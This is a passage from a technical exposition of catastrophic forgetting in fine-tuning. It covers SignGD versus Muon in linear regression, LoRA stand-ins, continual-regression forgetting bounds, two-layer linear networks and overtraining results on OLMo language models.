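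The perpendicular parts also make the weight change large under both optimizers. Only the part of $z$ that lies in the span of $A$'s rows can contribute to the fit, and for a random $A$ that part is about $\sqrt{r/n}$ times as long as $z$. An exact fit then needs a weight change whose spectral norm is about $\sqrt{n/r}$ times the minimum for full fine-tuning, or roughly 23 times for $n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$. Qu and colleagues argue that LoRA helps partly because a low rank inherently limits the extent of the update. In their stand-in, a lower rank brings the two optimizers' adapters closer together in the worst case but makes the weight change larger. Real LoRA can avoid much of this increase by turning the rows of $A$ towards $z$ during training, which the stand-in does not allow, or by stopping before the fit is exact.

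## Damage to the earlier task in linear regression

Both optimizers fit the fine-tuning example exactly, so any harm from a mismatch must be to what the model learned earlier. We can calculate that harm exactly when there is one pretraining example.

### Damage is different from size

Old-task damage is the loss on the pretraining example $(x, y)$ after fine-tuning on a new example $(z, b)$. If the pretrained weights fit the old example, then $W_0x = y$, and a correction $\Delta$ gives

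$$L_{\text{old}}(W_0 + \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|(W_0 + \Delta)x - y\|_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta x\|_2^2.$$

The damage depends only on how much $\Delta$ changes the prediction on $x$, so a small correction can do damage even when a larger one does none. For example, SignGD reaches the weights $(1, 1)$ on $x = (3, 1)$, $y = 4$. When these weights are fine-tuned on $z = (3, -1)$, $b = 4$, the initial residual is 2, and all three corrections below fit the new example.

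| Correction | $\Delta$ | Max-norm | Spectral norm | Old-task damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGD | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Idealized Muon | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| Perpendicular to $x$ | (0.33, −1) | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |

The correction perpendicular to $x$ is the largest in both norms and does no damage to the earlier task. Such a correction exists whenever $x$ and $z$ are not parallel, but nothing directs either optimizer toward it, because $x$ does not appear in the fine-tuning loss.

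### Upper bounds from the native norms

Size does limit damage from above. Corollary D.7 of Qu and colleagues gives one bound for each norm:

$$L_{\text{old}} \le \tfrac{m}{2}\|\Delta\|_{\max}^2\|x\|_1^2, \qquad L_{\text{old}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|_2^2\|x\|_2^2.$$

The first bound holds because each of the $m$ outputs can change by at most $\|\Delta\|_{\max}\|x\|_1$. The second follows from the definition of the spectral norm. Each optimizer's correction is the smallest in its native norm among all those that fit the new example, so it minimizes the corresponding bound. Qu and colleagues conclude that old-task damage is "controlled by the same native geometry" as the update budget.

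For SignGD's correction, the max-norm bound is exact when $z$ has the same signs as $x$ (or all the opposite signs) and every output has a residual of the same size. For Muon's correction, the spectral bound is exact when $z$ is parallel to $x$. Otherwise the true damage is smaller than the bound, so the bounds don't determine which optimizer does more damage.

### The exact damage has two factors

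Proposition D.8 of Qu and colleagues gives exact damage formulas for the LoRA stand-in. Setting $A = I$ turns them into the formulas for full fine-tuning:

$$D_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_0\|_2^2\,\frac{\langle \operatorname{sign}(z), x\rangle^2}{\|z\|_1^2}, \qquad D_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_0\|_2^2\,\frac{\langle z, x\rangle^2}{\|z\|_2^4}.$$

They also follow from the two corrections. Each correction has the form $\Delta = r_0v^\top$, where $v$ is $\operatorname{sign}(z)/\|z\|_1$ for SignGD and $z/\|z\|_2^2$ for Muon, so $\Delta x = \langle v, x\rangle r_0$.

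These formulas have a consequence that the paper doesn't draw. In both, the damage is a product:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_0\|_2^2 \times \langle v, x\rangle^2.$$

The pretrained weights affect only the first factor, through the residual $r_0 = b - W_0z$, and the fine-tuning optimizer affects only the second. The residual therefore cancels when we divide $D_S$ by $D_M$, and the ratio is the same for all pretrained weights. So if fine-tuning with SignGD causes less forgetting than fine-tuning with Muon after SignGD pretraining, it also causes less after Muon pretraining.

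Optimizer mismatch would instead require SignGD to do less damage after SignGD pretraining, and Muon to do less damage after Muon pretraining. With one pretraining example and one fine-tuning example, no choice of $x$, $y$, $z$ and $b$ can produce this pattern.

The table shows two fine-tuning examples. In both, pretraining on $x = (3, 1)$, $y = 4$ gives the weights $(1, 1)$ under SignGD and $(1.2, 0.4)$ under Muon.

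| Fine-tuning example | Pretraining | Residual | Damage from SignGD | Damage from Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = (1, -3)$, $b = 2$ | SignGD | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $z = (1, -3)$, $b = 2$ | Muon | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $z = (3, -1)$, $b = 4$ | SignGD | 2 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| $z = (3, -1)$, $b = 4$ | Muon | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning with Muon does less damage when $z = (1, -3)$, and fine-tuning with SignGD does less when $z = (3, -1)$, whichever optimizer was used for pretraining. The pretraining optimizer changes how much damage either one does. Muon pretraining leads to less damage here only because of the targets. If $b$ were $-2$ in the first example, the SignGD-pretrained weights would already fit that target and there would be no damage.

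The same examples show that the upper bounds can mislead. In both cases, the optimizer with the smaller bound in the pretraining optimizer's native norm does more damage. After SignGD pretraining, fine-tuning on $z = (1, -3)$ gives the corrections $(1, -1)$ under SignGD and $(0.4, -1.2)$ under Muon. The max-norm bound is 8 for SignGD and 11.52 for Muon, but SignGD's actual damage is 2, while Muon's is 0 because $z$ is perpendicular to $x$. After Muon pretraining, fine-tuning on $z = (3, -1)$ gives a spectral bound of 0.40 for SignGD and 0.32 for Muon, but Muon does about two and a half times as much damage as SignGD.

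### How far the factorization extends

Adding old examples doesn't change the conclusion. If the pretrained weights fit the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ exactly, the total damage is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|r_0\|_2^2\sum_i\langle v, x_i\rangle^2$, and the sum still doesn't contain $W_0$.

We can also measure how much fine-tuning changes predictions on random inputs. If the entries of $x$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta x\|_2^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|_F^2$. Muon's correction has the smallest Frobenius norm of all corrections that fit, so it changes these predictions the least on average. SignGD's average is larger by a factor equal to the square of the spectral inflation factor, and this square is about 1.57 when $z$ has many Gaussian entries. By this measure, Muon does no more damage than SignGD after either kind of pretraining. However, Qu and colleagues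 found more forgetting with Muon than with Adam in an Adam-pretrained language model.

Two changes to the model do break the factorization. One is to let pretraining leave an error. If the pretrained weights miss the old target by $e = W_0x - y$, fine-tuning changes the old loss by

$$\langle e, r_0\rangle\langle v, x\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_0\|_2^2\langle v, x\rangle^2.$$

The first term can be negative, in which case fine-tuning partly corrects the old error. Its size relative to the second term depends on $W_0$, so which optimizer is safer can depend on the pretraining.

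The other change adds a second fine-tuning example. The old example is $x = (1, 1, 3, 1)$ with $y = 12$, which SignGD fits with $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ and Muon with $(1, 1, 3, 1)$. The fine-tuning examples are $z_1 = (3, -1, 0, 0)$ with target 2 and $z_2 = (0, 0, 1, -3)$ with target −4. The SignGD-pretrained weights already fit $z_2$ and have a residual of −2 on $z_1$. The Muon-pretrained weights already fit $z_1$ and have a residual of −4 on $z_2$.

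| Pretraining | SignGD's correction | Damage from SignGD | Muon's correction | Damage from Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGD | (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | (−0.6, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.08 |
| Muon | (0, 0, −1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, −0.4, 1.2) | 0 |

Now the matched optimizer does no damage in either row and the mismatched one does some. SignGD is safer for learning $z_1$ and Muon for learning $z_2$, and the pretrained weights determine whether $z_1$ or $z_2$ still needs to be learned. Linear regression can therefore produce the mismatch pattern, but these targets were chosen to produce it. Setting the targets to 4 and 0 exchanges the roles of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then the mismatched optimizer is the harmless one in both rows. Explaining mismatch would require a reason why the first arrangement is more common than the second, and the implicit biases of the two optimizers don't provide one.

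### Damage under the LoRA stand-in

In the LoRA stand-in, with $A$ frozen and only $B$ trained, the damage formulas contain $Az$ and $Ax$ in place of $z$ and $x$. At rank one, SignGD and Muon reach the same $B$ and so do the same damage, which can be much larger than in full fine-tuning. With $x = (3,1)$ and $z = (1,-3)$ again, and a residual of 4, full fine-tuning does damage of 2 under SignGD and 0 under Muon. If the adapter has $A = (1, 0)$, then $Az = 1$ and $Ax = 3$, so both optimizers do damage of $\tfrac12 \cdot 16 \cdot 9 = 72$. The damage is large because the adapter can change only the first weight, which affects the old prediction three times as much as the new one.

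This is an extreme choice of $A$, but a random one also adds damage on average. Suppose $x$ and $z$ have the same length and meet at an angle $\theta$. In full fine-tuning with Muon, the second factor of the damage is $\cos^2\theta$. With a frozen Gaussian $A$ of rank $r$ above 2, its average over random choices of $A$ is

$$\cos^2\theta + \frac{\sin^2\theta}{r-2}.$$

For perpendicular inputs at rank 8, the average is 1/6, while full fine-tuning with Muon does no damage. The extra term appears because $A$ maps perpendicular inputs to vectors that are usually not perpendicular. The term is larger under SignGD. It also grows as the rank falls, so in the stand-in a lower-rank adapter causes more forgetting. This conflicts with the idea that LoRA protects pretrained knowledge by limiting the update, at least when training continues to an exact fit.

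### Sequences of tasks

So far, the model has been fine-tuned only once. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied how bad forgetting can get when a linear model learns many regression tasks one after another. Each task $m$ has a data matrix $X_m$, whose rows are inputs, and a list of targets $y_m$. The model has one output and $d$ weights, which start at zero.

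Their results rest on these assumptions:

- The rank of each $X_m$ is below $d$, so every task has infinitely many exact solutions.
- A single weight vector of length at most 1 fits all the tasks.
- No $X_m$ has a singular value above 1.
- Gradient descent runs to convergence on each task, without access to the others.

Forgetting after $k$ rounds is the squared error of the current weights, averaged over the tasks seen so far. It has no factor of ½, unlike the loss used above.

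The assumption that the tasks share a solution matters most, because without it no weights could fit all the tasks, even if the model were trained on them together. Evron and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for highly overparameterized models, such as very wide networks whose training is nearly linear in the weights.

Because gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point, each round projects the weights onto the set of solutions of the current task. If $w^*$ is the smallest weight vector that fits every task, then

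$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*),$$

where $P_t$ is the projection that removes everything in the span of the current task's inputs. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never move away from $w^*$. The model can still forget, because a step that brings the weights closer to $w^*$ can increase the error on an earlier task.

The same results apply to idealized Muon whenever it fits each task, since with vector inputs it ends at the same weights as gradient descent. They do not apply to SignGD.

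### Two tasks and the angle between them

Suppose each task has one input of length 1, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ meet at an angle $\theta$, and the true weight vector $w^*$ also has length 1. We can write

$$x_2 = \cos\theta\, x_1 + \sin\theta\, n,$$

where $n$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $x_1$. After the first task, the weights are $\langle x_1, w^*\rangle x_1$, so they are correct along $x_1$ and zero along $n$. The residual on the second task is therefore

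$$r_0 = \sin\theta\,\langle n, w^*\rangle.$$

Gradient descent then adds $r_0x_2$, which changes the prediction for $x_1$ by $r_0\cos\theta$. The squared error on the first task is

$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta\,\langle n, w^*\rangle^2 \le \cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta.$$

The bound is largest when the inputs are 45 degrees apart, where it is 1/4, and it holds with equality when $w^*$ points along $n$. It is again a residual factor times an overlap factor. When the inputs are nearly parallel, training on the first task already fits most of the second, so the correction is small. When they are nearly perpendicular, the correction is large but barely affects the first task.

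For tasks with several examples, Evron and colleagues use the principal angles between the spans of the two sets of inputs, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. They prove that learning the second task causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the targets, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. They note that neural networks in experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues also forgot little when tasks were very similar or very different. An earlier theoretical paper by Doan and colleagues had suggested that more similar tasks carry a greater risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace the disagreement to a loose upper bound on forgetting. Using Corollary D.7 to compare optimizers has the same weakness.

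Repeating the two tasks changes which angle is worst. After $k$ rounds of alternation, with $k$ even, the squared error on the first task is at most $(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta$.

| Angle | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.0037 |
| 18.4° | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.000003 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.00098 | below $10^{-29}$ |

Tasks at 45 degrees interfere strongly at first, but the weights soon converge to a solution that fits both. Nearly parallel tasks interfere little, but each round makes so little progress that some error remains for a long time. As the angle shrinks, the weights can take arbitrarily long to reach $w^*$. Evron and colleagues show that forgetting is still bounded, and that its worst case over all angles, averaged over the two tasks, is about $1/(2e(k-1))$ after $k$ rounds, or 0.02 after 10.

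### When each task appears only once

With more tasks, forgetting can be nearly total. Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting over $k$ tasks, each seen once, is within order $1/\sqrt{k}$ of 1, the maximum under their assumptions. Their construction keeps consecutive tasks similar, so that the weights stay far from $w^*$, and places most tasks near the first one and almost perpendicular to the last.

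A small version needs only two weights. Each task has one input of length 1, so its solutions form a line. The first 90 tasks are identical, with a target of 0, and $w^*$ lies on their solution line at a distance of 1 from the origin. The weights start at zero and already fit these tasks. Ten further tasks then turn the solution line about $w^*$ by 9 degrees each, until it is perpendicular to the original. Each of these tasks is similar to the one before and requires only a small change to the weights. Fitting it multiplies the weights' distance to $w^*$ by $\cos 9° = 0.988$, so after ten turns the squared distance is still 0.78. The squared error averaged over all 100 tasks is then 0.74, nearly all of it from the first 90.

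*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) gives another construction, with $d - 1$ tasks in $d$ dimensions, and proves that forgetting is at least $\tfrac18 - \tfrac{1}{4d}$. This bound doesn't tend to zero as the number of tasks grows.

These results are closer to ordinary fine-tuning than the ones for repeated tasks, because a developer who fine-tunes a model usually doesn't return to the pretraining data. But they are worst cases over task sequences designed to cause forgetting.

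### Repeating tasks in a fixed order

If the same $T$ tasks return in a fixed cycle, forgetting must eventually vanish. For $T \ge 3$ and more than $T$ complete cycles, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst case lies between

$$\frac{T^2}{24ek} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left\{\frac{T^2}{\sqrt{k}},\; \frac{T^2(d - r_{\max})}{2k}\right\},$$

where $k$ counts single rounds and $r_{\max}$ is the largest rank of any task.

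By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the weights to the first task's solutions equals the reduction in squared distance to $w^*$ when the weights are next projected onto those solutions. If forgetting is large, the next cycle must therefore bring the weights much closer to $w^*$. The squared distance to $w^*$ starts at no more than 1 and never increases, so forgetting cannot stay large for many cycles.

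The upper limit is often weak. With 10 tasks and 10,000 rounds, $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ is 1, which rules out nothing, while the lower limit is 0.00015. The other upper limit is below 1 only if $d - r_{\max}$ is below 200, and large models have far more than 200 weights.

For tasks with one example each, this procedure is the Kaczmarz method, which Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving linear equations one at a time. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, give much sharper limits that depend on how the inputs overlap. For $T$ inputs of length 1 that span $r$ dimensions, and a solution of length at most 1, their result implies that the total squared error after $c$ full cycles is at most

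$$\frac{r-1}{c}\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between inputs $i$ and $j$. If all the inputs are perpendicular, the limit is zero and one cycle is enough. For ten independent inputs whose pairwise cosines are all 0.1, the limit is $4.05/c$. The corresponding limit from Evron and colleagues is $450/c$, because it doesn't take the angles into account.

### Repeating tasks in random order

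Drawing each task at random removes the factor $T^2$. Evron and colleagues prove that expected forgetting is then at most $9(d - r_{\text{avg}})/k$, where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average rank of the tasks. They suspected that the dependence on the dimension $d$ was an artifact of their proof, and later work confirmed this in stages.

*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) replaced $d - r_{\text{avg}}$ with the smaller of $\sqrt{d - r_{\text{avg}}}$ and $\sqrt{T r_{\text{avg}}}$, and proved a rate of $k^{-1/4}$ that doesn't depend on the dimension. Attia and colleagues improved this rate to $k^{-1/2}$, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) improved it to $k^{-3/4}$. Dereziński and Dong then reached $1/k$ in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). They directed two AI models to produce the proof and checked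 it themselves. After 10,000 rounds, the four rates are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, ignoring constants.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a simpler proof of the $1/k$ rate and applies it to forgetting. Fitting one task exactly is the same as taking one gradient step of size 1 on half the squared distance to that task's solutions. The paper's theorem includes an explicit constant, so substituting this step into it bounds the expected squared error on a randomly chosen task by $9/k$. This has the same form as the bound of Evron and colleagues without the dimension.

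No continual learning scheme can do better than order $1/k$ in the worst case, according to a lower bound cited in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025). That paper's method reaches this rate by adding a penalty that grows over time. The 2026 proofs show that plain gradient descent reaches it without the penalty.

Random order isn't always better than a fixed cycle. Evron and colleagues found less forgetting with random order in a demonstration with 128 tasks in two dimensions, but they had designed the demonstration to be hard for the cycle. According to Yu and Diakonikolas, the fixed cycle is faster when the inputs overlap only weakly.

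### SignGD can forget forever

None of these guarantees holds for SignGD, and they can fail badly, as a small example shows. Suppose training alternates between $x = (3,1)$, $y = 4$ and $z = (1,3)$, $b = 6$, reaching an exact fit each time. The weights $(0.75, 1.75)$ fit both.

SignGD first reaches $(1,1)$, which fits $x$ and misses the target for $z$ by 2. Fitting $z$ adds $(0.5, 0.5)$ and gives $(1.5, 1.5)$, which misses the target for $x$ by 2. Fitting $x$ again subtracts $(0.5, 0.5)$ and returns the weights to $(1,1)$. These two steps repeat forever, and each causes old-task damage of 2. Because all the inputs are positive, SignGD changes both weights by the same amount and cannot reach a solution with unequal weights.

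Gradient descent and idealized Muon start from $(1.2, 0.4)$, which misses the target for $z$ by 3.6. Fitting $z$ leaves an error of 2.16 on $x$, and fitting $x$ again leaves an error of 1.30 on $z$. Each fit multiplies the error by 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the inputs, so after ten fits the error is 0.02.

The difference comes from the direction of the correction. Gradient descent moves at right angles to the set of solutions, so it cannot increase the distance to a shared solution. SignGD moves along $\operatorname{sign}(z)$, which is usually not at right angles to that set. If the weights differ from a shared solution by $(1, -1)$, fitting $z = (1,3)$ with SignGD changes the difference to $(1.5, -0.5)$, which is 12 per cent longer. The distance can grow by at most a factor of $\kappa_2(z)$, the spectral inflation factor, which is 1.12 for this input. Here the factor measures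 a real disadvantage of SignGD, but one that does not depend on which optimizer produced the starting weights.

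## Sensitivity that depends on pretraining: linear models with two layers

With a single weight matrix, pretraining affects fine-tuning only through the residual. With two layers, it can also affect fine-tuning through the particular weights it produces, because many pairs of layers compute the same function, and training on the same example can change these pairs in different ways.

### One function, several networks

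Take a network with one hidden unit. It multiplies two inputs by $v_1$ and $v_2$, adds the results and multiplies the sum by $u$:

$$f(x) = u\,(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2).$$

The output is still linear in the inputs, with effective weights $(uv_1, uv_2)$. Doubling $u$ and halving both entries of $v$ leaves the function unchanged. The three networks below all have effective weights $(1,1)$, so they all fit the old example $x = (1,0)$, $y = 1$. We fine-tune each by gradient descent on $z = (0,1)$, $b = 4$, where each has a residual of 3. Training on this example doesn't change $v_1$, and gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps $u^2 - v_2^2$ constant. The value of $u^2 - v_2^2$ and the condition $uv_2 = 4$ determine the endpoint.

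| $u$ and $v$ before | $u$ and $v$ after | Effective weights after | Old-task damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and (0.5, 0.5) | 2.51 and (0.5, 1.59) | (1.25, 4) | 0.03 |
| 1 and (1, 1) | 2 and (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and (2, 2) | 1.59 and (2, 2.51) | (3.19, 4) | 2.40 |

A one-layer model with weights $(1,1)$ would end at $(1,4)$ with no damage to its prediction for $x$, because $x$ and $z$ are perpendicular. With two layers, learning $z$ changes $u$, which also affects the prediction for $x$. The damage varies by a factor of about 75 between networks that compute the same function before fine-tuning.

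The pretraining optimizer can affect later sensitivity even when it doesn't affect the learned function, because it can determine which of these networks we get. Suppose we start with small positive weights and train on the input $(1,1)$ with target 2. SignGD changes $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ by equal amounts and ends at $u = 1$, $v = (1,1)$. Idealized Muon treats $u$ and $v$ as separate matrices and changes each by the same length, so it ends at $u = 1.19$, $v = (0.84, 0.84)$. Both networks have effective weights $(1,1)$. If we then fine-tune them on $z$ with gradient descent, as above, the first effective weight rises to 2 after SignGD pretraining and to 1.76 after Muon pretraining. This does not imply that fine-tuning should use the same optimizer as pretraining.

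Research on this kind of damage goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). According to the summary in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning every layer instead of only the last can improve predictions on data like the fine-tuning data but may worsen them on other data.

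### Features learned one after another

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied how sensitivity changes as pretraining continues. Their linear network computes $W_1W_2x$ with two square matrices. Its pretraining task is to match a fixed $d \times d$ matrix $A^{\text{pre}}$ on random Gaussian inputs, which gives the average loss

$$L_{\text{pre}} = \|W_1W_2 - A^{\text{pre}}\|_F^2.$$

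Infinitely many pairs of layers compute the only function that fits this task. Springer and colleagues call the singular values $\sigma_1^{\text{pre}} > \sigma_2^{\text{pre}} > \dots$ of $A^{\text{pre}}$ its features.

Both layers start with tiny weights and train by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. If the starting weights line up with the singular directions of $A^{\text{pre}}$, each singular value $s_i$ of the product $W_1W_2$ grows separately:

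$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 4s_i\,(\sigma_i^{\text{pre}} - s_i).$$

A tiny $s_i$ grows slowly at first because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer, which is also tiny. Larger features grow faster. If the features are 4, 2 and 1 and every $s_i$ starts at $10^{-6}$, the three values reach half their final size at times 0.95, 1.81 and 3.45. In a one-layer model, $s_i$ grows at the rate $2(\sigma_i^{\text{pre}} - s_i)$, so all three reach half their final size at time 0.35 if they start from zero.

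Springer and colleagues build on earlier proofs that a two-layer linear network learns features in order of size, from largest to smallest. There is a sequence of times $t_1, t_2, \dots$ such that at time $t_n$ the network has learned the $n$ largest features almost exactly and the others are still close to zero. The number of learned features therefore measures how long pretraining has lasted.

### Why a later feature can cost more than it gains

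The fine-tuning task is another matrix $A^{\text{ft}}$, with the same singular directions as $A^{\text{pre}}$ but different singular values $\sigma_i^{\text{ft}}$. In the ideal case, a feature that is exactly zero after pretraining stays at zero, because both layers have zero gradient in that direction. Every learned feature moves to its fine-tuning value independently of the others. After complete fine-tuning of a network with $n$ learned features, the pretraining loss is

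$$\sum_{i \le n}(\sigma_i^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2 + \sum_{i > n}(\sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2.$$

Learning feature $n$ during pretraining removes $(\sigma_n^{\text{pre}})^2$ from the second sum, but it adds $(\sigma_n^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_n^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the first. Since the values are positive, it adds more than it removes when $\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}$ is more than twice $\sigma_n^{\text{pre}}$.

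Suppose the pretraining values are $(4, 2, 1)$ and the fine-tuning values are $(4, 3, 3)$. The table also shows the effect of a penalty $\lambda\|W_1W_2 - W_1^0W_2^0\|_F^2$ during fine-tuning, where $W_1^0W_2^0$ is the pretrained product.

| Features learned | Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | Pretraining loss after, no penalty | Pretraining loss after, $\lambda = 2$ | Fine-tuning loss, no penalty | Fine-tuning loss, $\lambda = 2$ |
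|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.11 | 9 | 9.44 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.56 | 0 | 2.22 |

Without the penalty, fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by 0, 1 and 5 when the network has learned one, two and three features, respectively. This increase in damage is progressive sensitivity. What Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining begins when more pretraining makes the modified model worse overall. Here it begins with the third feature, which lowers the loss before fine-tuning by 1 but increases the damage from fine-tuning by 4.

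By Theorem 4.6, damage increases with every learned feature if $\sigma_i^{\text{ft}} > \alpha\sigma_i^{\text{pre}}$ for some $\alpha > 1$ and every $i$ after the first. Theorem 4.7 gives a condition for catastrophic overtraining. If the same inequality holds for all features after the $r$th with a large enough $\alpha$ (at least 2 in the ideal calculation), then without a penalty the pretraining loss after fine-tuning rises with every feature from the $r$th onwards.

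According to the rest of Theorem 4.7, a stronger penalty delays the start of overtraining but worsens the fit to the new task. With the penalty, each learned feature stops at the weighted average $(\sigma_i^{\text{ft}} + \lambda\sigma_i^{\text{pre}})/(1+\lambda)$. Learning another feature is then harmful only if $\sigma_n^{\text{ft}} > (2+\lambda)\sigma_n^{\text{pre}}$. With $\lambda = 2$, the third feature in the example no longer causes overtraining, but the fine-tuning loss rises from 0 to 2.22. No fixed penalty prevents overtraining in every case, because later pretraining features may be arbitrarily small compared with their fine-tuning values.

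The extra harm from long pretraining also depends on fine-tuning stopping before the unlearned features grow. In practice, these features are only close to zero, so they can grow during fine-tuning. In the example, a feature that starts at $10^{-6}$ would reach half its fine-tuning value of 3 after a time of 1.24. If fine-tuning lasted much longer than that without a penalty, all three networks would end at $A^{\text{ft}}$ with a pretraining loss of 5, however many features they had learned in pretraining.

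### Random noise instead of fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues also analysed what happens when independent Gaussian noise with variance $\gamma^2$ is added to every entry of both layers. Because the layers multiply, the noise in one layer is scaled by the weights in the other. For balanced layers with $n$ learned features, the expected pretraining loss is

$$\sum_{i>n}(\sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2 + 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i \le n}\sigma_i^{\text{pre}} + \text{constant}.$$

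Learning feature $n$ therefore changes the noisy loss by $(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n^{\text{pre}})\,\sigma_n^{\text{pre}}$, which lowers the loss if the feature is larger than the threshold $2d\gamma^2$ and raises it if the feature is smaller. The model learns larger features first, so the loss can fall and then rise. For the features $(4,2,1)$ and $\gamma^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 1.5, and the loss is 12.7, 11.7 and 12.2 after one, two and three features.

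In a one-layer model, noise adds $d^2\gamma^2$ to the loss whatever the weights are, so longer pretraining cannot make the model more sensitive. With two layers, sensitivity also depends on how the function is factored into $W_1$ and $W_2$. Multiplying $W_1$ by 2 and dividing $W_2$ by 2 leaves the function unchanged but increases the middle term of the formula by a factor of 2.125.

### Tests on language models

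Springer and colleagues looked for overtraining in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for instruction following, and chose the learning rate for each checkpoint that maximized performance on the new task. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a question-answering benchmark. It performed about as well as models pretrained on half as many tokens.

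The effect appeared in OLMo-1B above about 2.5 trillion pretraining tokens, but Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 at the onset in OLMo-1B, so the larger model could still show the effect with much longer pretraining. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining didn't lower the score on the new task, but it did lower the scores on some older tasks.

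These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run whose learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as token count. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The increase in perplexity from Gaussian noise of a fixed size grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, as did the increase from fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate. At large enough noise levels or learning rates, the final perplexity first fell and then rose with longer pretraining, as in the linear model.

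Tuning the learning rate for the new task removed some of the harm. For the 30-million-parameter model, perplexity on the original web text still eventually worsened for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and perplexity on the new task worsened for two. The linear model explains the worse performance on the original task but not on the new one. In the example above, its fine-tuning loss without a penalty falls from 18 to 9 to 0 as pretraining continues.

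### Token count, learning rate and sharpness

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe forgetting in terms of the curvature of the pretraining loss. If pretraining has made the gradient small, a small correction $\Delta$ raises that loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the pretrained weights, and $\Delta$ is written as one long vector. In one-layer regression, the inputs alone determine $H$, so pretraining cannot affect it. In the two-layer model of Springer and colleagues, $H$ depends on the weights. The sum of its diagonal entries is $4d\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i^{\text{pre}}$, which grows with every learned feature. This growth produces the noise result.

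Curvature also depends on the learning rate. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is unstable in a direction whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so large steps tend to keep training away from sharp regions, where the loss rises steeply around the weights. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining lets the model enter such regions, and that this, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining.

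Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in five language models by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, were trained with a long period of constant learning rate followed by a decay. Sharpness was flat during the constant period and rose quickly once the decay began. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. They state that this correlation doesn't establish that the decay caused the sharpness.

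This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on token count, or with the two-layer theory, where sensitivity increases as the network learns more features even though the learning rate never changes. The small-model experiments of Springer and colleagues do not settle the question because, although all their runs ended at a learning rate of zero, a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates.

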